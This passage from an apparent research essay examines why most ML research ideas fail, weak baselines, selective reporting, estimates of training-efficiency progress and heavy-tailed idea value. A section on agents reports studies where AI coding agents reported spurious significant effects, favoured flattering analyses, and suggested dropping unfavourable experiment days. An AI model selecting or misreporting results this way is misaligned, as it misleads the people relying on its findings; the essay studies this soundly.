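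The success rate also depends on how ambitious the ideas are. Si and colleagues trained a language model to propose ideas that scored well when run. The average score rose on both tasks, but the best score did not. On the pre-training task, the model learned to repeat two simple changes, which made up 51 of its 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 by the end. This wasted fewer runs, but the model rarely proposed anything else that might have scored higher.

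## Whether low success comes from the ideas or from research incentives

The success rate may be low because good ideas are rare. If so, it should stay low even where nobody needs to publish, such as inside a company or in an AI agent's research loop. Alternatively, researchers may pursue whatever they can present as a win, because wins get papers accepted. In that case, the success rate should rise once everyone uses the same strong baseline and reports failures.

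These predictions are hard to test because a stronger baseline also leaves less room for improvement, which could hide the benefit of better-chosen ideas. To test them cleanly, researchers could give two groups the same task and baseline, reward one for publishable gains and the other for lasting ones, and count every trial. Nobody seems to have done this, so the evidence is indirect.

### A culture that rewards wins

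In 2018, Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning researchers were producing results faster than they were improving their experimental standards. They blamed a culture that "emphasizes wins", meaning new methods that beat earlier ones on a benchmark. Lin (2019) took up this complaint in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, published in a journal for search engine researchers. Lin notes that some public leaderboards rank methods by differences in the fifth decimal place, which are far smaller than the usual variation between random seeds.

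In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt describe a 2009 study by Armstrong and colleagues, who found that papers on search engines had repeatedly compared new methods with the same weak baselines. The papers reported many improvements, but these added up to little overall progress. A shortage of good ideas can't explain this by itself, because it would have led to few reported gains if the comparisons had been fair.

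Lipton and Steinhardt also argue that reviewers prize technical novelty, so authors may present a complicated model even when the gain came from tuning or cleaning the data. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague advised adding equations to a paper because reviewers find them convincing. They also note that investors have sometimes funded a company based on a single paper.

Several readers objected to Lipton and Steinhardt that a research culture that rewards wins might produce more real discoveries than a careful one. They compared this to model training, where noisy steps often reach a good model sooner than exact ones. The 2012 paper that made neural networks dominant in image recognition combined several techniques without testing each separately, and some later proved unnecessary. Waiting for those tests might have delayed a major advance. Lipton and Steinhardt accept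 the point but think most careful checks take only a few extra days.

### Counting weak baselines in fluid simulation

The most detailed evidence for the incentives view comes from physics. Engineers use partial differential equations to describe how fluids move, and standard programs solve them approximately by dividing space into a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce the answer faster.

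McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two rules for comparing machine learning fairly with a standard program. The two methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard program must be an efficient one for the problem. They found 82 articles that compared the two methods' speed or the amount of computation they needed. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning did better, and 60 of the 76 broke at least one rule.

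McGreivy and Hakim then re-tested ten of the articles against stronger baselines, and the standard program won seven times. One well-known article had reported a thousandfold speedup over a program using a grid of 64 by 64 cells. A different program needed only 7 by 7 cells, which cut the speedup to a still useful sevenfold. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited articles on simple problems, so the share of claims that held up, three in ten, is not an estimate for the whole field.

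To look for signs that authors leave out bad news, they also examined 60 articles on another technique, physics-informed neural networks, which researchers generally know to be slower than standard programs on these problems. Only five of the 60 mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard programs. Some authors may have thought a known weakness wasn't worth repeating, so this doesn't prove that they meant to hide it. But someone who read only the abstracts would get much too favorable an impression.

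McGreivy and Hakim attribute only part of the problem to incentives. Many machine learning researchers know little about numerical methods, and specialists in those methods publish few benchmarks. An honest team under no pressure could therefore also choose a weak baseline, and its mistakes would tend to favor the method it knew best. But lack of expertise doesn't explain why authors report speed only when it is good.

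We can't calculate the trial success rate from these counts, or from other re-tests, because nobody knows how many attempts the authors abandoned. Registered reports, one of the reforms McGreivy and Hakim recommend, would help to measure it. Reviewers judge the plan before anyone runs the experiment, and the journal promises to publish the result whether it is positive or negative. If many machine learning researchers used registered reports with strong baselines, we could use the share of positive results to estimate the success rate for ideas that reviewers considered worth testing.

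### Why the reported winner is usually a lucky one

Published results can overstate gains even if every experiment is fair. Suppose twenty groups test the same useless idea, and each has a 5% chance of seeing a gain by luck. The chance that at least one group sees a gain is 64%, so if only successful groups publish, the literature will probably contain a false gain. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) suggests that competition may lead researchers to publish only their best results, which has the same effect within a single group.

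As Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, explain, the option that did best in an experiment did so partly because of noise, so its measured result is too high on average. The size of the error is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let the true effects of k ideas follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and let the measurement noise have standard deviation e. If m is the average maximum of k standard normal draws, then

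average measured gain of the winner = μ + m·√(s² + e²)

average true gain of the winner = μ + m·s²/√(s² + e²).

For twenty ideas, m is 1.87. Suppose s and e are both one point and the average idea is one point worse than the baseline, so about 16% of ideas help. On average, the winner then appears to gain 1.64 points but really gains 0.32, so a re-test would remove four fifths of the reported gain.

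If the average idea were two points worse, with researchers' incentives and methods unchanged, only about 2% of ideas would help. The winner would still appear to gain 0.64 points, but on average it would actually be 0.68 points worse than the baseline. A reported win is more likely to be false when good ideas are rarer. Vanished gains can therefore result from selective reporting and a shortage of good ideas together.

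### Tuning on the test set

Gains may also vanish because researchers choose settings with the same data they use for the final score. If this caused most vanished gains, a simple rule against it would fix the problem. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* measured the effect by training 36,000 models. For each model type, the researchers drew 30 random settings, chose one with the validation set and one with the test set, and compared the two on the test set. They repeated this 30 times with new splits of the data.

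On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, choosing with the test set raised accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points. It made no difference in 48% of the repetitions, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings. On MRPC, a smaller test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points.

Tuning on the test set matters more when only one method gets that advantage. On MRPC, the language model DeBERTa scored 86.2% with proper tuning, and RoBERTa scored 86.0%. Tuning only RoBERTa on the test set would have raised its score to 87.1%, putting it ahead of DeBERTa.

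The experiments used random search, which doesn't learn from earlier scores. A person or an agent who adjusts each trial based on the scores so far could fit the test set more closely. The experiments also don't measure what happens when many groups use one benchmark for years and publish their best results.

Searching for the best instructions for a language model creates a similar problem. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran such searches for eleven models on mathematics and law questions. The best instructions scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value on average. Not all of this gap was luck, because the reference value gives nearly equal weight to every shortlisted set of instructions, including the weaker ones.

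They also tried a method that estimates the luck better. They chose the best instructions using half of the questions, scored them on the other half, and averaged the scores over ten random splits. For both subjects and both search methods, these scores were on average 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the winner's own score. A difference of that size can reverse a conclusion. In one search, the best instructions for the model GLM-4 appeared to raise its mathematics score from 25.5% to 25.7%, but the ten-split method gave 24.8%, which is below the original score.

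Reusing test data can therefore produce false gains of about a point, enough to affect close comparisons such as those between LoRA variants. An effect that size is far too small to explain the doubled accuracies in metric learning or the thousandfold speedups in fluid simulation, which weak baselines explain much better.

### Agents without careers

AI agents offer a partial test of the incentives view, since they have no careers to advance and the loop that runs them can record every failure. Their low success rates on strong baselines therefore suggest that good ideas are scarce. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes agents in industry that tried to improve two large models for ranking search results or recommendations, and kept 10 of 64 changes to one model and 5 of 43 to the other.

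Redesigning the system raised the success rate on the first model from 16% to 30%, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the ideas. Some of the rise probably came from better coding, because the share of malformed edits fell from 34% to under 1%. If those rates counted malformed edits as failures, the success rate among working edits rose only from about 24% to 30%. The researchers had also found that their original measure of success didn't reliably predict results with real users.

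The decline in success during a run is stronger evidence. In the AutoSOTA logs described earlier, helpful changes became less common as the baseline improved, and Ji and Ding found that their average gain fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. The agent's incentives did not change during a run, so they can't explain the decline. Ji and Ding think useful changes become rarer and the agent gets worse at judging them.

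Agents might also fail because they search too narrowly. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that without outside direction, research loops tend to settle into small refinements of their current best version. If so, good ideas may be common in places the agent never looks. A low success rate in a loop therefore shows that the agent's own proposals seldom work, but doesn't establish that good ideas are rare.

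A defender of the incentives view can also reply that human incentives shape agents too, because agents learned what a promising idea looks like from the same literature and their developers reward them for the same kinds of scores. Agents can also select flattering results. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant effect 54% to 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for a single test chosen in advance.

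Gunsilius and colleagues then reran agents on random parts of real datasets to see whether the results influenced which analysis the agents chose. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose its original analysis when the result looked favorable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On another dataset, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but was still 2.4 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant.

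Instructions can strengthen this tendency. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), one agent supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs under neutral instructions, and in 18 of 20 when told to choose the defensible result that best fit the hypothesis. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes product tests in which experimenters wanted good news and the agent sometimes suggested dropping days with unfavorable results. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that such practices, along with unfair comparisons, go largely unchecked in automated research.

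Agents don't always behave this way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that a review of all the code and model outputs from two research projects found no hidden or misrepresented results. Seven of the eleven people asked had expected the agent to select results or analyses that made its conclusions look stronger.

This evidence is mostly about what agents report, so it doesn't explain why their trials fail. Selective reporting makes success look more common, but a loop that scores every trial automatically still records the failures. The argument about the literature is stronger. If reviewers reward novelty, published papers will contain many elaborate ideas and few simple ones, and an agent trained on them may also propose elaborate ideas more often than simple ones.

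Prime Intellect's experiment gives this reply some support, since its agents succeeded with known methods but not with new ideas. Demanding novelty, as peer reviewers also do, may therefore lower the success rate directly. But the result also fits the view that good new ideas are rare, and it comes from only one task.

### What each cause implies for a screen

Research incentives probably explain much of the gap between published gains and re-tested ones, since they encourage authors to accept weak baselines and leave out failures. They don't explain the low success rates in automated loops well, and the shrinking room for improvement fits that evidence better. It is still unknown how far incentives have shaped the ideas themselves, and results from automated loops can't show this while the agents draw their ideas from published papers.

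If good ideas are merely rare, published results would still be useful for training a judge, although they include too few failures. Authors claimed a win in 76 of the 82 fluid-simulation articles, so a judge that always predicted a win would match their claims 93% of the time without having learned anything. A judge trained on published results might still rank ideas sensibly while overestimating how many would succeed, and a laboratory could correct that overestimate with a log of its own failures.

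If incentives have distorted the results, the effect on a judge trained on them depends on the kind of error. Luck adds random errors, which make good and bad ideas harder to tell apart but matter less with more data. Weak baselines can add a consistent bias, which more papers of the same kind would reinforce. McGreivy and Hakim found that articles with weak baselines tended to report larger gains, so a judge trained to favor ideas with large published gains could learn to favor those that were tested least fairly.

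Results from one shared test would be safer training data for a judge. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a loop that ran nearly 1,800 trials, including 600 controls, with a scoring program that the agents' code could not alter. The loop recorded failures as well as successes. Training data drawn from such records would include the results of ideas nobody would have published, though the judge might still inherit the agents' narrow choice of what to try.

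## How training efficiency improves quickly when most ideas fail

Most changes that people or agents test against a strong baseline add nothing, yet the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling several-fold a year. Both can be true if a field runs enough trials, because even a low success rate then yields many gains. It is less clear that progress came that way. A few large changes may account for most of the improvement, and the measured rate may overstate what new ideas contributed.

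### How researchers estimate the rate

If a model reaches a given score with a third of the compute that a model from the previous year needed, efficiency has tripled in a year. Newer models usually have both better methods and more compute, so researchers have to separate their effects.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known historical estimate in 2024, from data on hundreds of language models. They found that training efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, a rate usually rounded to threefold a year. Whitfill later argued that the total could be about ten times too high, because models with better methods also tended to use more compute. That would lower the rate to about twofold a year.

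Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, then assumed that

ability = k · ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much ability rises with compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share one recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Keeping ability constant while b rises by that much means cutting compute by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

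The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold improvement a year, and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, so sixfold is a rough central estimate.

Higher estimates, from 16-fold to 60-fold a year, describe catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing ability falls. They come from finding the least compute any model had needed to reach a given score by each date, then fitting a line through these minimums. For example, the Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with about a tenth of the training compute.

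Critics call these figures unreliable because the yearly rate varied from twofold to about 30,000-fold depending on the score chosen. Later models may also do better because they use more computation before answering, or because their developers trained them for the benchmarks. Measuring progress by how quickly models catch up also overstates the supply of new ideas, since a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers.

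In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of getting a given benchmark score from an AI falls 13-fold a year. The rate is about 75-fold a year when a score is first reached and 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition brings the price down. Prices can also fall because chips get cheaper or a smaller model does the job, so the 13-fold rate doesn't measure training efficiency.

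Progress inside the leading companies is harder to observe. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that algorithmic progress was the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

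Part of that progress came after pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan used these models to show how much reinforcement learning can add. Most re-tests of optimizers and network designs measured pretraining, so the low success rates they found may not apply to improvements made after pretraining.

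Pretraining progress has also sped up, at least at OpenAI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. More compute also lowers the loss, so this can't be converted directly into a rate of efficiency improvement.

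### How many ideas a sixfold gain takes

Suppose every adopted idea makes training 5% more efficient. After n such ideas, efficiency has grown by a factor of 1.05^n, so a sixfold gain takes ln 6 / ln 1.05, or about 37 ideas. If 5% of trials succeed, finding them takes about 730 trials. In general, for a yearly gain of R, a gain per idea of g and a trial success rate of p,

trials per year = ln R / (p · ln(1 + g)).

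These are the numbers for a sixfold gain:

| Gain per idea | Ideas adopted | Trials if 20% succeed | Trials if 5% succeed | Trials if 2% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 | 900 | 3,600 | 9,000 |
| 5% | 37 | 180 | 730 | 1,840 |
| 10% | 19 | 94 | 380 | 940 |
| 40% | 5 | 27 | 110 | 270 |

A large company could easily run two small trials a day, or 730 a year. Karpathy's research loop ran about 700 in two days, though on a very small model. Its 20 improvements made training 11% faster in total. About 17 such two-day runs would give a sixfold gain if improvements kept coming at the same rate, but they probably wouldn't, since success rates in other loops fell as the baseline improved.

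Small gains are also hard to detect. In the 300-million-parameter model described earlier, results varied between random seeds by the equivalent of about 5% of compute, as much as the gain from one of these ideas. A researcher would need about eight runs of each version for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. Testing 730 ideas that carefully would take about 6,000 runs. A team that ran each idea once would save most of that compute, but it would reject many good ideas and adopt some useless ones.

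The number of trials needed would fall if a few ideas produced much larger gains than the rest. It would rise if gains overlapped, or if ideas that worked on small models failed on large ones.

### A public record of small gains

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which many accepted changes have added up. Entrants train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 processors, and the fastest program holds the record. Entrants must repeat their runs to show that the program reaches the target reliably. Each record comes with its code, so the next entrant can build on it.

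The contest began in 2024 with a program that took 45 minutes. A better learning rate and a newer way of encoding word order cut the time to 31.4 minutes, and the Muon optimizer, which was introduced in the contest, cut it to 24.9. By January 2025 the 20th record was just under three minutes. On average, each record was about 15% faster than the one before, and many combined several changes.

The record at the end of 2025 was 2.1 minutes, about 21 times faster than the original program. This averages about a sevenfold gain per year, close to the central estimate for the field. But progress slowed sharply, from a 15-fold gain in the first eight months to a 1.4-fold gain in the next eleven, as one would expect if entrants found the easy improvements first.

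The contest shows that small gains can accumulate quickly, but its list of records leaves out failed attempts, so the list can't show how often attempts succeed. The list also includes changes that have little to do with learning. For example, one record came from installing a newer version of the PyTorch software, which cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar task, in which Claude has to make the training code for a small model run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3× with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52× with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×. Large speedups are easier to reach when the starting code leaves so much room for improvement.

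### How much came from two large changes

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to see how much it contributed. In a small modern Transformer, they replaced the activation function, normalization, encoding of word order, learning-rate schedule and optimizer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

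Most of the speedups were small, and a few changes accounted for most of the total. The common learning-rate schedules hardly differed, changes to the activation function and the encoding of word order helped a little, and changes to normalization and the optimizer each gave less than a twofold speedup.

The gains also overlapped. The separate speedups, including the one from replacing an LSTM with a Transformer, multiply to 21.7 times, but the combined changes gave only 7.9 times. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the expected gain was missing. With the same overlap in the calculation above, a sixfold yearly gain would take about 55 ideas instead of 37, and about 1,100 trials.

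The researchers then included estimates from other papers for inventions they had not tested. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, improved efficiency by a factor of about 2, better data by about 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens by about 1.6. With these included, the total gain at small scale was about 76-fold, roughly 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain to be explained.

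To look for the rest, they trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared how quickly the loss fell as compute grew. It fell at nearly the same rate for a modern Transformer and one without four of the later improvements, so those improvements gave about the same speedup at every size. The loss fell more slowly for the LSTM, so the Transformer's speedup over it grew from 7.9 times at one level of loss to 29 times at a lower one. They estimated a speedup of about 77 times at the amounts of compute typical of 2017.

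Another large change was in how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. A 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the two rules perform about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but the older rule wastes more and more compute as training runs grow.

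They extrapolated both effects to a typical large training run of 2023, about 10^22 operations:

| Change | Speedup at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes studied | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

If these figures are right, the smaller changes contributed very little. About twenty ideas worth 5% each would compound to a 2.6-fold gain, which is fewer than two ideas a year from 2012 to 2023. Rapid progress would then be consistent with low success rates, because it would not have depended on many ordinary ideas succeeding.

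The LSTM estimate is the least certain of the three because it extends a trend from tiny models over several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction and found that the two large changes still made up most of the total.

A deeper problem is that the LSTM may be an under-tuned baseline. Gundlach and colleagues tuned its learning rate at different sizes and based its design on the LSTMs that Melis and colleagues had carefully tuned. But few people have studied how to train large LSTMs, while researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues admit that a much wider search could narrow the gap between the two. They had similar trouble with stochastic gradient descent, which they could hardly get to work with large batches, although another group had found settings that brought it close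 to Adam.

### Why the rate depends on the baseline and on scale

When a method's speedup grows with compute, a single yearly rate can be misleading. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^(−a) for a Transformer trained with compute C, and to C^(−b) for an LSTM, with a larger than b. The LSTM then needs compute proportional to C^(a/b) to match the Transformer, so

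speedup of the Transformer ∝ C^(a/b − 1).

A Transformer's speedup over an LSTM rises with compute, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, trained on compute that grows 4.1-fold a year, would become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM. At that rate, ten times as much compute roughly doubles the speedup. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same models would have a constant speedup of 2.

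Measuring the rate against an old baseline can therefore lead researchers to mistake gains from building larger computers for gains from new ideas. The sixfold estimate could have a related problem, because Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test whether better methods help equally at every scale and assumed that they do.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) proposes a way to separate the effects of new methods and added compute. In an invented example, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times as much compute as it used in 2025. Its 2025 methods would have needed about 3.3 times the 2026 compute to match that model. With the 2025 amount of compute, however, the speedup from the 2026 methods is 2.5 times. The smaller figure is the right one for judging how much new ideas would add if compute stopped growing.

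Davidson guesses that AI companies remeasure their progress every few months, so a growing speedup inflates their estimates only slightly. If so, it inflates comparisons with an LSTM over eleven years much more than a company's estimates of its recent progress. Companies could show whether this is right by publishing both measurements.

### Data, unpublished methods and tuning

Better training data may explain more of the progress than better models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han combined published model recipes from different years with public text collections from different years, all between 2019 and 2025. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because the loss on one fixed text would favour whichever collection resembled it most. They report that better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models a 3.7-fold gain,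 and that the two gains were mostly independent.

Together they amount to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, and data accounts for about two thirds of that on a logarithmic scale. The 2019 collection held only about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the newest collections draw on the whole web and are filtered with trained classifiers to pick useful text. The re-tests of optimizers and network designs held the data fixed, so they don't measure how often ideas for improving data work.

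These experiments used at most 10^19 operations, and Patel and Han doubt that data quality matters as much for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, but a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality than with repeated passes over a small, clean collection.

They also warn against judging work on models by efficiency alone, because much of it made larger training runs possible by preventing breakdowns or reducing the memory they need. Anthropic similarly describes most progress between rare breakthroughs as scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. A fix that keeps a huge run from failing may show no benefit in an ablation on a small model, so small re-tests could count it as a failure even though later progress depended on it.

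Unpublished methods could account for some of the remaining gap. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied fall short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of about 6.5. The researchers suggest that better data, errors in their extrapolation or many smaller innovations could explain the difference, and note that some methods may not be widely known. But the 2024 estimate may be too high, and if Whitfill's correction is right, there is no gap to explain. Secret methods are a more plausible explanation for recent progress, because the leading companies now publish little about how they train their models.

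Tuning alone can also produce large gains. Wen and colleagues found that raising the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe sped up training by up to a factor of two, about as much as 14 ideas that each add 5%. The change to Chinchilla scaling was partly a correction of the same kind. Later researchers traced the faulty 2020 rule it replaced to experiments on models that were too small, an incomplete count of parameters and a learning-rate warm-up period that did not change with model size. A laboratory that judged only proposals for new methods would miss gains like these, which come from rechecking settings already in common use.

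## When a few ideas carry most of the value

Some good ideas are worth far more than others. The more their worth varies, the more a screen's value depends on its decisions about the few best ones.

### Thin and heavy tails

Statisticians often describe this kind of inequality with the Pareto distribution. If X is the gain from a good idea and x_min is the smallest gain that counts, then

P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^α.

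The exponent α sets how quickly gains become rarer as they get larger. A low exponent gives a heavy tail, in which very large gains are uncommon but frequent enough to matter. A normal distribution has a thin tail, so gains many standard deviations above the average almost never occur.

Ideas with gains above a threshold t account for a share (t / x_min)^(1−α) of the total value. They make up a fraction q = (x_min / t)^α of all ideas, so their share can also be written as q^(1 − 1/α). These formulas hold only when α is above 1, because otherwise the average gain is infinite.

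The exponent also determines how much a larger supply of ideas helps. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives that the typical best of K draws from a Pareto distribution grows as K^(1/α). The last column below uses this result:

| Exponent | Share held by top 1% | Share held by top 20% | Best idea when the number of ideas grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
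| 1.2 | 46% | 76% | 6.8 times as good |
| 2 | 10% | 45% | 3.2 times as good |
| 3 | 5% | 34% | 2.2 times as good |

### Are machine learning ideas heavy-tailed?

Some evidence suggests that a few ideas carry most of the value, but it is thin. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let an agent try about a hundred changes to an unusual image network over ten weeks. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. The first change gave 21.4 of those 26.9 points, or 79.5% of the gain, and the next largest change to the network's design gave only 0.8 points.

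The first change added a feedforward layer, a standard part of Transformers that the starting design lacked. When a baseline lacks something essential, adding it will naturally account for most of the gain. The agent later started from a much better design on ImageNet, where two of 18 changes succeeded, for a total gain of 0.26 points. This was also a single run, so another agent might have found its gains in a different order.

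Gundlach and colleagues likewise attribute most of the language-model progress they reconstructed to two ideas, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. Gains in the nanoGPT speedrun look much less concentrated. Muon was its best-known invention, but the record that introduced it accounts for only about 8% of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale.

A heavy tail can also consist of failures. When Hu and Tang measured the effects of rewritten instructions, most of the extreme values were catastrophic failures rather than great successes. A laboratory with results like these would have good reason to screen out disastrous ideas, but no reason to expect a rare idea good enough to make up for all the others.

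Nobody appears to have estimated α from a large set of machine learning trials, so values such as 1.2 are only illustrative. A good estimate would require many successes, each measured precisely. With 20 successes and a true α of 2, the standard error would be about 0.45 even if every measurement were exact.

### The square-root rule

If gains follow a normal distribution, a simple rule gives the value of a judge's favorite idea. Let the true gains of k ideas have mean μ and standard deviation s, and let ρ be the correlation between the judge's predictions and those gains. The predictions then account for a share R² = ρ² of the variation in gains.

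Suppose predictions and gains are jointly normal. An idea whose prediction is z standard deviations above the average prediction then has an expected gain of μ + ρ·s·z. With m again as the average maximum of k standard normal draws, the judge's highest prediction is m standard deviations above average, and so is the gain of the truly best idea. This gives

average gain of the top-ranked idea = μ + ρ·s·m

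average gain of the best idea = μ + s·m.

A judge gets a fraction ρ, or √R², of the best idea's advantage over the average idea. With an R² of 0.49, a judge gets 70% of that advantage, and with an R² of 0.25, half. Bansal and colleagues use this rule to interpret their tests of language models.

The judge's pick captures a smaller share of the best idea's gain when gains are measured from the baseline instead of from the average idea, because the average idea usually makes things worse. Suppose the average idea loses one point, the standard deviation is one point, and there are twenty ideas, so m is 1.87. The best idea then gains 0.87 points over the baseline on average. With an R² of 0.49, the judge's favorite gains 0.31 points, which is 36% of the best idea's gain, compared with 70% when both are measured from the average idea. With an R² of 0.25, the judge's favorite loses 0.06 points.

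### What heavy tails do to the rule

With a heavy tail, a few extreme ideas can largely determine R². Imagine 100 ideas, of which 99 have normally distributed gains with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The last idea gains or loses 30 points. Three judges show how far the rule can be off:

| The extreme idea | What the judge can do | Rank correlation | R² | Share of best idea's advantage, by the rule | Actual share |
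|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 30 | Recognizes only the extreme idea | 0.17 | 0.90 | 95% | 100% |
| Gains 30 | Is right about all the others, but predicts zero for this one | 0.98 | 0.10 | 32% | 7% |
| Loses 30 | Recognizes only the extreme idea | 0.17 | 0.90 | 95% | 11% |

The second judge ranks the ideas almost perfectly but misses nearly all the value. The third has a high R² because it can spot the one disastrous idea, but that doesn't help it choose among the other 99. If α is below 2, the variance of the gains is infinite, so R² never settles to a fixed value as the sample grows and instead depends on which extreme ideas happened to be in the test.

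Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in real experiments on speeding up a language model's output. A language model with access to past records ranked new changes better than a simple method that looked up similar past changes, with a rank correlation of 0.88 compared with 0.62. But when each chose three of 16 candidates, the language model's best choice was on average 2.5 tokens per second slower than the fastest candidate, compared with 1.6 for the simple method. In the other four settings where they made this comparison, the language model chose better.

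Heavy tails can make a judge's job easier as well as harder. If the judge's error is about one point for every idea, an idea worth 30 points is almost impossible to miss. The rule is then too pessimistic, because the judge only needs to tell a huge gain from an ordinary one.

This advantage depends on how the judge handles large effects, which all the models tested by Bansal and colleagues underestimated. Underestimating every effect by the same proportion doesn't change the ranking, so it does harm only if a laboratory requires a minimum predicted gain before it approves a run. Underestimating only the largest effects is worse because it can lower their rank. If the judge predicts a gain of about two points for the 30-point idea, with its usual error of one point, about a dozen ordinary ideas will rank higher on average.

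When an idea is unfamiliar, a cautious judge may predict a result close to the average and so underrate a valuable idea. People make the same mistake. *Real-world experiments* describes a change to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose value nobody recognized until an experiment showed that it raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States.

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent was similarly cautious in choosing what to try. It relied on a small set of well-known papers, and after a bold idea failed, it proposed only small changes for several turns. Late in the project it repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different design, then proposed another variation on the current one. The loop's rule of keeping only immediate improvements may explain much of this, but Safdar and Saadeldin think the reluctance to try bold ideas came from the model itself.

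### What a rejected success costs

Suppose good ideas follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2, and a screen keeps 80% of ordinary good ideas but only half of the top 1%. The top 1% hold 46% of the value and the rest hold 54%, so the screen retains

0.5 × 46% + 0.8 × 54% = 66%.

The screen keeps about 80% of the good ideas. With an exponent of 3, it keeps 79% of the value, nearly the same share. With an exponent of 1.2, it keeps 89% of the value if it keeps all of the top 1%.

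A screen can be worth using even if it loses 34% of the value. If only 10% of ideas are good and the screen also lets through 30% of the useless ones, the laboratory runs about 35% of its ideas and gets 66% of the value, which is 1.9 times as much value per run as it would get without a screen. If it has plenty of other ideas, it can use the saved compute to run those and get more value in total.

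The loss is more serious when good ideas are scarce. It is also more serious when the judge rejects the same kind of idea every time, because running more approved ideas never recovers that kind. Results also depend heavily on luck, which the average doesn't show. Among 100 good ideas there is typically one from the top 1%, and this screen has an even chance of rejecting it.

### When many small tests beat a few precise ones

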